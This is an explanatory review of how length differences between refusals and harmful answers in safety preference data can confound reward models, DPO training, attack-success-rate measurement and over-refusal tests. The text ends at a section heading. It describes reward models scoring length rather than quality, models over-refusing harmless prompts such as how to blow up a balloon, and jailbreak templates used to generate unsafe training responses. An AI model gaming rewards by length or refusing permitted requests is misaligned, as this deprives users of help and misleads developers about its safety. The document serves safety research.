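# Matching response length in safety preference data and its effect on attack success rates

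## Background on preference pairs, refusals and attack success rates

Much of the data that developers use to make the large language models behind chatbots safer consists of preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same harmful request, one labeled as better. The better answer is usually a refusal. Refusals tend to be short, and answers that carry out a harmful request tend to be long, so a model trained on these pairs may learn to prefer short answers and learn little about harm. Length matching, which many papers call length control, means changing or filtering the pairs until the better and worse answers have similar lengths. Researchers usually judge the result by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests to which the trained model gives a harmful response.

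### Preference pairs and where the responses come from

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to research ways to make counterfeit money. Suppose one response is "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and another discusses papers, inks and printers for several paragraphs. The request (the prompt), the two responses and a label marking which response is better make up a preference pair. The response labeled better is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. A safety preference dataset is a collection of such pairs on harmful or sensitive prompts, where the label mainly reflects safety.

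The same two responses can earn opposite labels depending on whether annotators judge helpfulness or harmlessness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank every pair once for each. When the paper's example prompt asks how to become a serial killer, the fuller and better organised answer is ranked higher for helpfulness and the refusal is ranked higher for harmlessness.

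In the large safety datasets, models write the responses and people or other models label them, though people can also write the responses, as they do on question-and-answer websites. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced an early and much-used collection. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models and at each step picked the more helpful response or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Dai and colleagues instead used self-generated data, sampling responses from the model they were training. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built a larger dataset of 44,600 prompts, most also written by models, and 166,800 labelled comparisons between responses from three Llama-family models. To get varied responses, they sampled one with the default settings and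 ten more with greater randomness, then kept good ones that did not resemble each other. Humans and an AI system labelled the results jointly.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, describes a more recent method that doesn't require humans to compare the two responses. Five open models generate candidate responses to each prompt. For harmful prompts, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. The developers obtain unsafe responses either by asking directly and using a safety classifier to pick out the harmful outputs, or by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak template, which is wording that gets around a model's safety training. For safe prompts, the chosen response is an ordinary answer and the rejected one is a needless refusal. The developers then pick one chosen and one rejected candidate at random to form the pair.

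Developers also mix sources within a pair. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several such mixtures in *More is Less*. Some pairs set a model-written response that people had preferred in an existing dataset against a response from the model in training. Others used a response from a stronger model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the chosen one. The study also included pairs made entirely from the trained model's own responses, with another model picking the best and the worst. Two responses from the same model share its typical length and layout, whereas responses from different models may differ in length and in other ways unrelated to safety.

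### What training does with a pair

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a score. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected response and $R$ for the score. The probability that the chosen response wins is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_w)}}{e^{R(x,y_w)} + e^{R(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

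The probability $P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher. Training the reward model minimizes the loss, which is the average of $-\log P$ over all pairs, and this pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on its own responses, shifting it towards those that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

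Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each response in a pair, it divides the probability the model currently assigns to that response by the probability assigned by a fixed copy from before training. It then adjusts the model to raise this ratio for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pairs for harmful prompts, in which the chosen response refuses and the rejected response complies.

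Neither method contains a term for safety. The preference label is the only training signal, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses will lower the loss, whether or not the labellers had it in mind.

### Attack success rate, judges and over-refusal

The usual test of a safety-trained model is to send it harmful prompts and count the failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts formally. A judge $J$ takes a prompt $P$ and the response of the model $L$, and returns 1 if the response meets the criterion for a successful attack and 0 if it does not. For $n$ prompts with one response each, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average verdict:

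$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P_i);\,P_i\big).$$

The simplest attack is to send the harmful prompt unaltered. An attack may also rewrite the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase.

The judge is seldom a person. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models and found purpose-built classifiers in 39 of them, general language models prompted to act as judges in 35, a search for stock refusal phrases in 14 and human annotators in 13, often in combination. An ASR depends on the judge as well as on the model and the prompts. When Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same responses from two models, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The cutoff also matters. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the ASR was 4.6% if a 3 counted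 as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Wang and colleagues use the strict cutoff, with GPT-4o as judge, so their ASR excludes responses that GPT-4o found harmful to a lesser degree.

A low ASR does not establish that safety training went well, even if the judge is perfect. A program that returned "I can't help with that" to every prompt would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, or false refusal in some papers. The standard example is a model that misreads a request because of its surface wording. Kim and Kim trained a model that correctly refuses to explain how to blow up a house but also refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon.

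Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes XSTest as a test set containing safe prompts that share the wording or topics of unsafe ones. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses in full or in part. Counting partial refusals is useful because a model can decline part of a harmless request and still sound cooperative.

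Two models can comply with harmful prompts at the same rate but differ widely in how often they comply with safe ones. Kim and Kim fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two versions of a small safety dataset. In one version, each response opened with a stock refusal sentence and then explained the reason; the other version kept only the explanation. Both resulting models complied with 2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a common test set. On the safe prompts of XSTest, the model trained with the refusal sentence complied with 39% and the other with 71%. On a second set of harmful prompts, the model trained with the refusal sentence complied with 2% and the other with 6%.

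Models that score higher on safety often refuse more harmless prompts too. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal rates. In its example, the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of harmless prompts. If length matching, or any other change to the training data, lowers the ASR but raises over-refusal, the model may only have become more likely to refuse prompts in general.

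### Why length can be a confound

Refusals are short partly because developers ask for short ones. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal "hard refusal" for their work at OpenAI as a brief apology and a statement of inability to comply, "without excess verbosity". Under their sample instruction, annotators score responses from 1 to 7. They give this ideal refusal a 7, subtract a point for each undesirable quality, such as a judgmental tone, and give any response with disallowed content a 1. Harmful answers have no such reason to be brief, and a useful answer to the counterfeiting request must name materials and steps.

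Lengths are usually counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. If the chosen response is a plain refusal, it may take 20 tokens, while the rejected harmful answer takes 200. The length gap is the chosen response's length minus the rejected response's length, or −180 in this case. In a dataset full of such pairs, length is a confound for safety, meaning that the two vary together and training or measurement may respond to length instead of safety.

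Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model could easily exploit the difference in length. Suppose the score is minus one hundredth of the number of tokens. The 20-token refusal then scores −0.2 and the 200-token harmful answer −2.0, a difference of 1.8, so the formula gives the refusal a 0.86 probability of winning. The loss on this pair drops from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.15, even though the score contains no information about harm. If the harmful response is instead a 15-token tip and the safe one a careful explanation of 150 tokens, the same score gives the safe response only about a one in five chance of winning. Real reward models can use many other features, so experiments are needed to determine how much they rely on length.

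In helpfulness data, by contrast, the preferred response tends to be the longer one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons in three helpfulness datasets. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer than the losing ones and not necessarily safer. Developers who train on both kinds of data may thus reward brevity on harmful prompts and length on ordinary ones. The preferred length can also differ within a single safety dataset. When the rejected response to a safe prompt is a needless refusal, as in the *Nemotron 3 Nano* recipe, it will probably be the shorter response.

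An average over a whole dataset can hide length gaps between chosen and rejected responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in the published version of the helpful and harmless data from 2022, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Opposite gaps in the helpful and harmless halves could cancel out in these averages, but the same analysis found that most individual differences were close to zero, so cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Large gaps are common enough in safety data to be worth checking for, though not every dataset has one.

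Not every safe response is short. In the safety data that Kim and Kim started from, most responses already followed the refusal with an explanation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved further away from one-line refusals. The training multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a response that declines the dangerous part, gives reasons and offers alternatives scores higher than a bare refusal. Such responses can run to several paragraphs, which shrinks the length gap and may reverse it.

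Longer refusals are not obviously safer or less safe than short ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares 998 responses that all count as refusals, to avoid confounding from comparing refusals with harmful compliance. One training method produced much longer refusals than training on a fixed refusal sentence, but the average harmfulness score was the same after rounding. The comparison is observational, since nobody varied length on its own. Mu and colleagues also treat brevity as part of a good hard refusal, so developers may have intended some of the length gap in a dataset.

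Even if training picks up the length difference in safety preference data, removing that difference may not lower the ASR. A model could respond to length and still refuse harmful requests reliably, or it could lose the length cue and rely on another shortcut instead, such as the stock apology. Testing whether removing the difference lowers the ASR requires an experiment that changes the lengths and then attacks the trained model, as Wang and colleagues did.

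## Measuring the length gap in a preference dataset

Before changing any lengths, a developer needs to know whether the chosen and rejected responses differ in length and how well that difference predicts which response was chosen. It is worth running several simple calculations, because a dataset can look balanced on one measure and unbalanced on another.

### Token counts and signed gaps

The length count should cover only the response. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt and, in a conversation, the same earlier turns. Counting that shared text makes the responses look longer and more alike in length than they are.

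Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ. *RewardBench* (2024), a test set for reward models, gives lengths in Llama 2 tokens, while *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for long answers, uses the o200k_base tokenizer. The sensible choice is the tokenizer of the model being trained, since that model will process the text in those tokens.

The length gap should be measured after any filtering. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) dropped examples longer than 512 tokens, as counted by each model's own tokenizer, so two models could train on slightly different versions of the same dataset.

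For pair $i$, with $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, the signed length gap is

$$g_i = |y_{w,i}| - |y_{l,i}|.$$

The mean gap equals the mean chosen length minus the mean rejected length, so it adds nothing to those two averages. The median gap, however, shows the difference in a typical pair, and the 5th and 95th percentiles show how large the gaps get in each direction. All three have to be calculated from the individual gaps, because the median chosen length minus the median rejected length generally doesn't equal the median gap.

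### The accuracy of a length-only rule

A length-only rule picks the chosen response from length alone. The simplest version for safety data always picks the shorter response. If a tie counts as half right, its accuracy over $n$ pairs is

$$A_{\text{shorter}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[g_i<0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[g_i=0]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The opposite rule, "longer is chosen", has an accuracy of one minus this. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, explain the danger with a hypothetical case: if 80% of the winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The rule ignores the size of the gap, so a difference of one token counts as much as a difference of 500. That is a reason to report the percentiles beside it.

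In helpfulness data, Singhal and colleagues found that the rule "the longer response is chosen" has an accuracy of 55.7% on WebGPT, which has long answers to open questions, 59.6% on Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% on RLCD, where a model wrote both responses and prompts steered one of them to be worse.

The length-only rule's accuracy is not far above chance, but the reward models trained on the same datasets ranked only 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the test pairs correctly. The rule therefore achieved between 44% and 50% of the trained models' improvement over chance. This doesn't prove that the reward models used length, since other features may favor the same responses.

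A reward model can easily learn a cue that only weakly predicts the labels. Shen and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models still reached 85–94% of their usual accuracy, even though a feature that perfectly predicted the original labels would have matched only 70% of the altered ones. A reward model might similarly learn a rule based only on length almost completely, even if the rule is right in only 70% of pairs, though the experiment did not test length.

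The sign of the gap also divides a dataset into two subsets. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) separates test pairs with a longer chosen response from those with a longer rejected one. Always ranking the longer response higher scores 100% on the first subset and zero on the second, so a trained model can be checked for the same pattern by scoring it on each subset separately.

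### Equal averages with a usable cue

Suppose the chosen responses in four pairs have 20, 20, 20 and 340 tokens, and each rejected response has 100. Both averages are 100, so the mean gap is zero. The individual gaps are −80, −80, −80 and +240. Their median is −80, and the chosen response is shorter in three of the four pairs.

A better rule is to pick the response that doesn't have 100 tokens. This identifies the chosen response every time, because every rejected response has exactly 100 tokens and no chosen response does. A reward model could apply this rule by scoring each response by the distance between its length and 100 tokens. The chosen responses would then score 80 or 240 and the rejected ones zero.

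Real safety data would be less regular but could have a similar shape. Chosen responses might be a mixture of one-line refusals and long, careful explanations, with the harmful answers in between. To look for such patterns, a developer can train a small decision tree (a predictor built from a few yes-or-no thresholds) on the lengths of both responses, in random order, to predict which one was chosen. The developer should measure accuracy on pairs held out of training, because a flexible rule can fit chance patterns in the data.

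Plotting the two sets of lengths together is quicker and often sufficient. *Long-form RewardBench* does this and finds that chosen and rejected responses are both mostly between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, with noticeably more short responses among the rejected ones.

Filtering can also create a length gap. In the four-pair example, a limit of 300 tokens per response would remove the last pair and change the mean gap from zero to −80, even though the remaining responses are unchanged.

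Even when two models' answers have similar average lengths, one answer in a given pair can still be much longer than the other. *RewardBench* includes a 95-prompt subset intended to hold length roughly constant. Its chosen answers come from Llama 2 Chat 70B, whose answers average 1,790 characters, and its rejected ones come from the weaker Guanaco 13B, whose answers average 1,774.

### Published figures

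The hh-rlhf dataset, the released version of the helpful and harmless data from 2022, has the most published length figures. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report a mean length of 79.6 for chosen responses and 75.7 for rejected ones, with medians of 57 and 51. The unit is apparently tokens, which the paper uses for length elsewhere. The mean gap of 3.9 tokens is much smaller than the standard deviation of the lengths, which is about 74.

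The 956 and 940 characters reported in *Preference learning in shades of gray* almost certainly include the shared dialogue, which would explain why they look inconsistent with this. The paper doesn't state what it counted, but its sample rows print whole conversations. At roughly four characters per token, the responses that Park and colleagues measured would be only about 320 and 300 characters long, leaving about 640 characters of shared text on each side.

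Subtracting one length from the other removes the shared dialogue and leaves a gap of 16 characters, or about 4 tokens, which agrees with the other measurement. Including the dialogue makes the percentage gap smaller because it adds the same amount to both lengths. Chosen texts are 1.7% longer with the dialogue included, while chosen responses alone are about 5% longer.

| Dataset | Measured by | Mean length, chosen | Mean length, rejected | Longer response is chosen |
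|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, responses only | Park and colleagues | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | not given |
| hh-rlhf, probably whole dialogues | *Preference learning in shades of gray* | 956 characters | 940 characters | not given |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | Park and colleagues | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | not given |
| WebGPT | Singhal and colleagues | not given | not given | 55.7% |
| Stack | Singhal and colleagues | not given | not given | 59.6% |
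| RLCD | Singhal and colleagues | not given | not given | 63.1% |
| Mix of eight datasets | Liu and colleagues | not given | not given | about 60% |

None of these rows covers safety data alone. A search found no figures for the length gap in PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails or the harmless half of hh-rlhf, though some may exist. All three datasets are public, so a developer can compute the gap.

The indirect evidence is slight. Liu and colleagues plotted lengths for each dataset in their mix, including PKU-SafeRLHF. They name three other datasets as having longer chosen responses on average, but not PKU-SafeRLHF. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data and found a correlation of about −0.3 between its scores and response length. That would fit a negative gap in the harmless half of hh-rlhf, but the correlation describes the trained model, not the data. Wang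 and colleagues published length distributions for the pairs in their experiment, which used different mixtures of responses.

### Separate figures for prompts, labels and sources

Opposite length gaps in helpfulness and safety pairs can cancel in the pooled mean, which weights each group's mean by its number of pairs. If safety pairs make up 10% of a dataset and have a mean gap of −180 tokens, a mean gap of +20 tokens in the other 90% brings the pooled mean to zero.

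Response length remains a usable cue because a reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input and can apply a different length rule to each kind of prompt.

Opposite length gaps can also arise within safety data. *RewardBench* takes 154 prompts from XSTest that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. A full or partial refusal is the chosen response for the first group and the rejected response for the second. The same set of models supplied responses for both groups.

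Suppose every refusal were shorter than the answer it is paired with. The rule "the shorter response is chosen" would be right on all 154 harmful prompts and wrong on all 250 safe ones, for a pooled accuracy of 38%. A developer who saw only that number would conclude that longer responses tend to be chosen, even though the shorter response is chosen on every harmful prompt. Some of the real refusals run to several paragraphs, so the actual figures are probably less extreme.

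The pooled figure reveals almost nothing about safety pairs when they are a small share of the data. Liu and colleagues studied a mix of about 700,000 pairs. It includes only the helpful half of hh-rlhf, and at most 26,874 pairs, or about 4%, come from PKU-SafeRLHF. The longer response won in 60% of all pairs, which could mean that it won in none of those safety pairs and 62% of the others, or in all of them and 58% of the others.

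Some datasets also need a separate length gap for each label. *BeaverTails* (2023), like the data of Dai and colleagues, has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, with 361,903 annotated pairs in the larger release. When the two labels disagree on a pair, their length gaps are the same size but have opposite signs. The relevant gap is the one for the label used in training.

The last breakdown is by the model or person that wrote each response. In *Long-form RewardBench*, many chosen responses come from proprietary models and most rejected ones from smaller models. The paper cautions that the greater number of short responses among the rejected ones does not necessarily indicate a bias towards length, since the stronger models may write better answers.

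Length and source are even harder to separate in the refusal subsets of *RewardBench*. GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, and a version of Mistral 7B without safety training wrote the harmful answers. The benchmark's developers preferred GPT-3.5's refusals to GPT-4's because they were more varied and detailed. Length, authorship and safety all change together in these pairs, so a reward model's high score could reflect any of them.

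A table with a row for each model that wrote chosen responses and a column for each model that wrote rejected ones helps separate these effects. Pairs in which the same model wrote both responses show how much of the gap remains when the model doesn't vary. The table is unnecessary for BeaverTails if all its responses came from Alpaca-7B, as those in its test set did according to *Granite Guardian* (2024). The hh-rlhf responses come from a single family of models, and Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair are much more alike in meaning than those in UltraFeedback, a widely used helpfulness dataset. This is consistent with the small length gap in hh-rlhf, although responses with similar meanings can still differ in length.

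Each split leaves fewer pairs, so the estimate is less certain. With 154 independent pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a result of 56% could easily be chance.

The margin of error widens further when pairs share a response, because those pairs are not independent. The smaller release of *BeaverTails* has 30,207 responses and 30,144 annotated pairs, so each response appears in about two pairs on average, and one very long response can affect the length gap in both. Researchers can estimate a margin that accounts for this overlap by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole prompts, with all their pairs, and recalculating the accuracy each time.

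## Whether reward models score length instead of safety

Researchers can check a reward model for a length preference by sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing their scores with their lengths. Reward models trained on helpfulness data often score longer responses much higher. There is less evidence from safety data. In the main experiment, shorter responses scored somewhat higher, but the reward model could have been responding either to length or to refusals.

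### Length in helpfulness reward models

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They then calculated the linear correlation between length and score within sets of eight responses to the same prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. These are large values, given that the longer response is the chosen one in only 56–63% of the pairs.

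Next they used reinforcement learning to train language models against these scores. The average response grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and the scores rose too. To find out how much of the rise came from length, they sorted the responses into 20-token buckets and compared the average score before and after training within each bucket. If bucket $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ responses and $\bar R_b$ is its average score,

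$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar R_b^{\text{after}} - \bar R_b^{\text{before}}\right).$$

If training only makes responses longer, they move into higher-scoring buckets while the average score within each bucket stays the same, so this sum is zero. On WebGPT, the sum was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, so only 2% of the gain came from anything other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

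The 2% is a rough estimate, because the WebGPT responses from before and after training overlapped little in length. In another run, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model held the average response to 120 tokens. Length still accounted for most of the gain in that run, with 15% coming from other factors.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on the number of tokens:

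$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. A language model trained on this reward won 56% of WebGPT comparisons against the starting model, and one trained on the learned reward won 58%. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. The comparisons came from simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may themselves favor longer answers.

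Extra length alone does not explain these wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average length of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length-only reward won more often with just 118 tokens, so training must have changed its responses in other ways too. The experiment shows that the learned rewards added little to a crude length target on this test, but it doesn't show that the annotators judged responses by token count.

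### Length balancing and "easy" examples

If the preference for long responses comes from the training pairs, balancing those pairs by length should remove it. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length gap and discarded some so that, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in as many pairs as it was 20 tokens shorter. They also tried adding pairs that contained one response to the prompt and one to a different prompt, and labeled the on-topic response as chosen. The table compares both changes with ordinary training.

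| Training data | Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Original pairs | Correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced pairs | Accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Length-balanced pairs | Correlation with length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Off-topic pairs added | Accuracy | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Off-topic pairs added | Correlation with length | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

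Balancing nearly eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but barely changed it on RLCD, and accuracy fell on all three. Some of that drop was expected. The longer response was still usually the preferred one in the test pairs, so a reward model that stopped using length lost a useful cue. Balancing also left fewer training pairs. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model barely beat chance, which suggests that the original model had learned almost nothing besides length.

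The result on Stack is more encouraging. A language model trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter responses than the starting model (148 tokens versus 203) and won 57% of comparisons against the model trained on the ordinary reward. On RLCD, the corresponding model won only 44%.

Singhal and colleagues take the remaining correlation on RLCD as a sign that length bias can be hard to eliminate. The correlation could remain high, though, even if the reward model ignored length itself. Balancing makes length useless for predicting the labels in the training pairs, but a reward model can still learn to reward specific detail, and detailed responses tend to be longer.

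The off-topic pairs roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, with no loss of accuracy. This is likely because a reward model can rank these pairs correctly only by relating the response to the prompt, which a length rule doesn't do.

To see where the length preference came from, Singhal and colleagues averaged the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores for each pair over several passes of training. Most averages were near zero, which means the reward model had barely learned those pairs. When the model ranked a pair by a wide margin, whether correctly or incorrectly, the response it scored higher was usually the longer one. They suggest that a small set of "easy" pairs, which a length rule ranks correctly, has an outsized effect because the reward model can learn so little from the rest.

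This account is probably incomplete. Training only on low-confidence pairs, about half of each dataset, lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

Many safety pairs may be easy in the same sense, since length or a stock apology is often enough to pick out the refusal.

### The harmlessness reward model

The correlation of about −0.3 that Singhal and colleagues found on Anthropic's harmlessness data comes from a single experiment in an appendix. As before, they measured it within sets of responses to the same prompt. The reward model ranked 68% of held-out pairs correctly, and reinforcement learning on its scores alone did not lengthen the language model's outputs.

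They describe this as finding no length correlation, which is true of the bias they were studying, a preference for longer responses. But a correlation of −0.3 means that shorter responses tended to score higher. The relationship is much weaker than on the helpfulness datasets. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear fit accounts for roughly 9% of the variation here and 52% on WebGPT.

Their explanation is that short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless. That is plausible, but the appendix includes no balancing experiment or length-only reward for harmlessness, so we can't tell from it whether the reward model used length. They also noticed that the language model's outputs eventually "started to look strange", and concluded that harmlessness has its own shallow features that training can exploit, though they don't identify them.

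*Preference learning in shades of gray* found that refusal did not strongly distinguish chosen from rejected responses in the released helpful and harmless data. Because this result combines both halves of the data, it doesn't show how often refusals separate the two responses on harmful prompts. Refusals could still matter there if they tend to be chosen in one half and rejected in the other.

### When a preference for short responses is legitimate

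Suppose a language model answers the counterfeiting request eight times, with four 20-token refusals and four 200-token sets of instructions. A reward model that detects harm perfectly gives each refusal a 1 and each set of instructions a 0. The correlation between length and score is then −1, the same as for a reward model that only counts tokens and scores shorter responses higher. A good safety reward model should therefore show a negative correlation whenever the safe responses are shorter.

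Length is a confound if the score changes with length while safety stays the same. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) drew this as a causal diagram, with length as an outside factor that affects the learned reward alongside what people actually prefer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, give a precise condition. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been if the response had length $z$. The reward $r$ does not depend on length if

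$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

The condition compares versions of the same response, so long and short responses can have different average scores. Refusals may score higher than harmful instructions, but padding a refusal must not change its score.

Changing the length of a response often changes its content as well. A longer set of counterfeiting instructions may be more usable and so deserve a lower safety score. A longer refusal may lecture the user, or it may point them to a safe alternative. The OpenAI guidelines that Mu and colleagues described would penalize the lecturing. Developers have to decide whether they want brevity before treating a preference for shorter responses as an error.

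The error matters most when the harmful response is short and the safe one is long, because reinforcement learning could then push the language model towards the harmful one.

### A four-way test of length and safety

A developer can separate the effects of length and safety on a reward model's scores by writing four responses to each harmful prompt: a short refusal, a long refusal, a short harmful answer and a long harmful answer. The table shows how three hypothetical reward models would score them. The first gives one point for safety, the second subtracts a hundredth of a point for each token, and the third does both.

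| Response | Tokens | Safety only | Length only | Safety and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 20 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Long refusal | 200 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Short harmful answer | 20 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Long harmful answer | 200 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

All three models rank the short refusal above the long harmful answer, which is the usual pair in safety data. Comparing responses of equal length identifies the length-only model, because it gives them equal scores. The mixed model passes that check and fails only when the long refusal is compared with the short harmful answer. A test set of length-matched pairs would therefore miss a reward model that responds to safety but gives length too much weight.

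Averaging the four scores gives the size of each influence. With $R_{s}$ for refusals and $R_{h}$ for harmful answers,

$$\text{safety effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(R_{s,\text{short}} + R_{s,\text{long}}) - (R_{h,\text{short}} + R_{h,\text{long}})\right],$$

$$\text{length effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(R_{s,\text{long}} + R_{h,\text{long}}) - (R_{s,\text{short}} + R_{h,\text{short}})\right].$$

For the mixed model, the safety effect is 1.0 and the length effect is −1.8. Calculating the length effect separately for refusals and harmful answers would be useful. The figure for refusals is easier to interpret because a longer harmful answer may contain more harm.

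*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with nearly this design. Its safety portion has 284 harmful prompts and 157 harmless prompts that look harmful. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, each in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and similar formatting. Across the safety portion, the concise versions average 25 tokens for chosen responses and 29 for rejected ones, and the detailed plain-text versions average 172 and 183. Comparing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine results per prompt.

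The benchmark groups these results by difficulty. In "easy" comparisons the chosen response is more detailed or more heavily formatted, in "normal" comparisons the styles match, and in "hard" comparisons the rejected response is more elaborate. These names make sense only if reward models favor elaborate responses. On harmful prompts, a reward model that had learned "short means safe" would instead be least accurate on the "easy" comparisons. A developer checking safety data should therefore look at harmful prompts separately and not rely on the overall "hard" score.

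In an example about Schrödinger's cat, which is unrelated to safety, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence with a wrong key term. Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's. Across the four domains of *RM-Bench*, a leading reward model ranked only 46.6% of the "hard" pairs correctly.

In the safety comparisons, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and a Llama model without safety restrictions wrote the harmful answers, so authorship changes along with safety. GPT-4o also produced the concise versions by summarizing the longer ones, and a 29-token summary of harmful instructions probably leaves out much of the detail that made them dangerous. Comparing short and long refusals avoids the authorship problem and most of the problem with harmful detail.

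### How reward models rank different refusals

Comparing different kinds of refusal is another way to look for a preference for short ones. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had GPT-4o write five responses to each query: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offers related information, a deliberately vague partial answer and a full answer. Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored the responses. The queries came with no stated motive, a benign motive or a malicious one. Some looked harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, and others looked harmful.

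On the harmless-looking queries, most reward models scored full and partial answers highest when the motive was benign, and bare refusals and refusals with reasons highest when it was malicious. The same five kinds of response were available under both motives, so a fixed preference for short responses cannot explain the change, and the reward models must have been using the prompt.

The five reward models disagreed on harmful-looking queries. Two ranked full answers first whatever the user's motive, while the others ranked them lower. Several ranked bare refusals first when the motive was malicious. The models often ranked partial answers last, even though the 480 people in the accompanying user study preferred them to every kind of refusal.

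The low rank of partial answers is consistent with reward models that score explicit refusals higher, since the partial answers contain no phrase such as "I can't". Zheng and colleagues did not match the responses for length, so their rankings can't show how much length contributed. Adding long versions of the bare refusal and short versions of the partial answer would help separate the effect of length from that of explicit refusal.

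### Debiasing methods from 2025 and 2026

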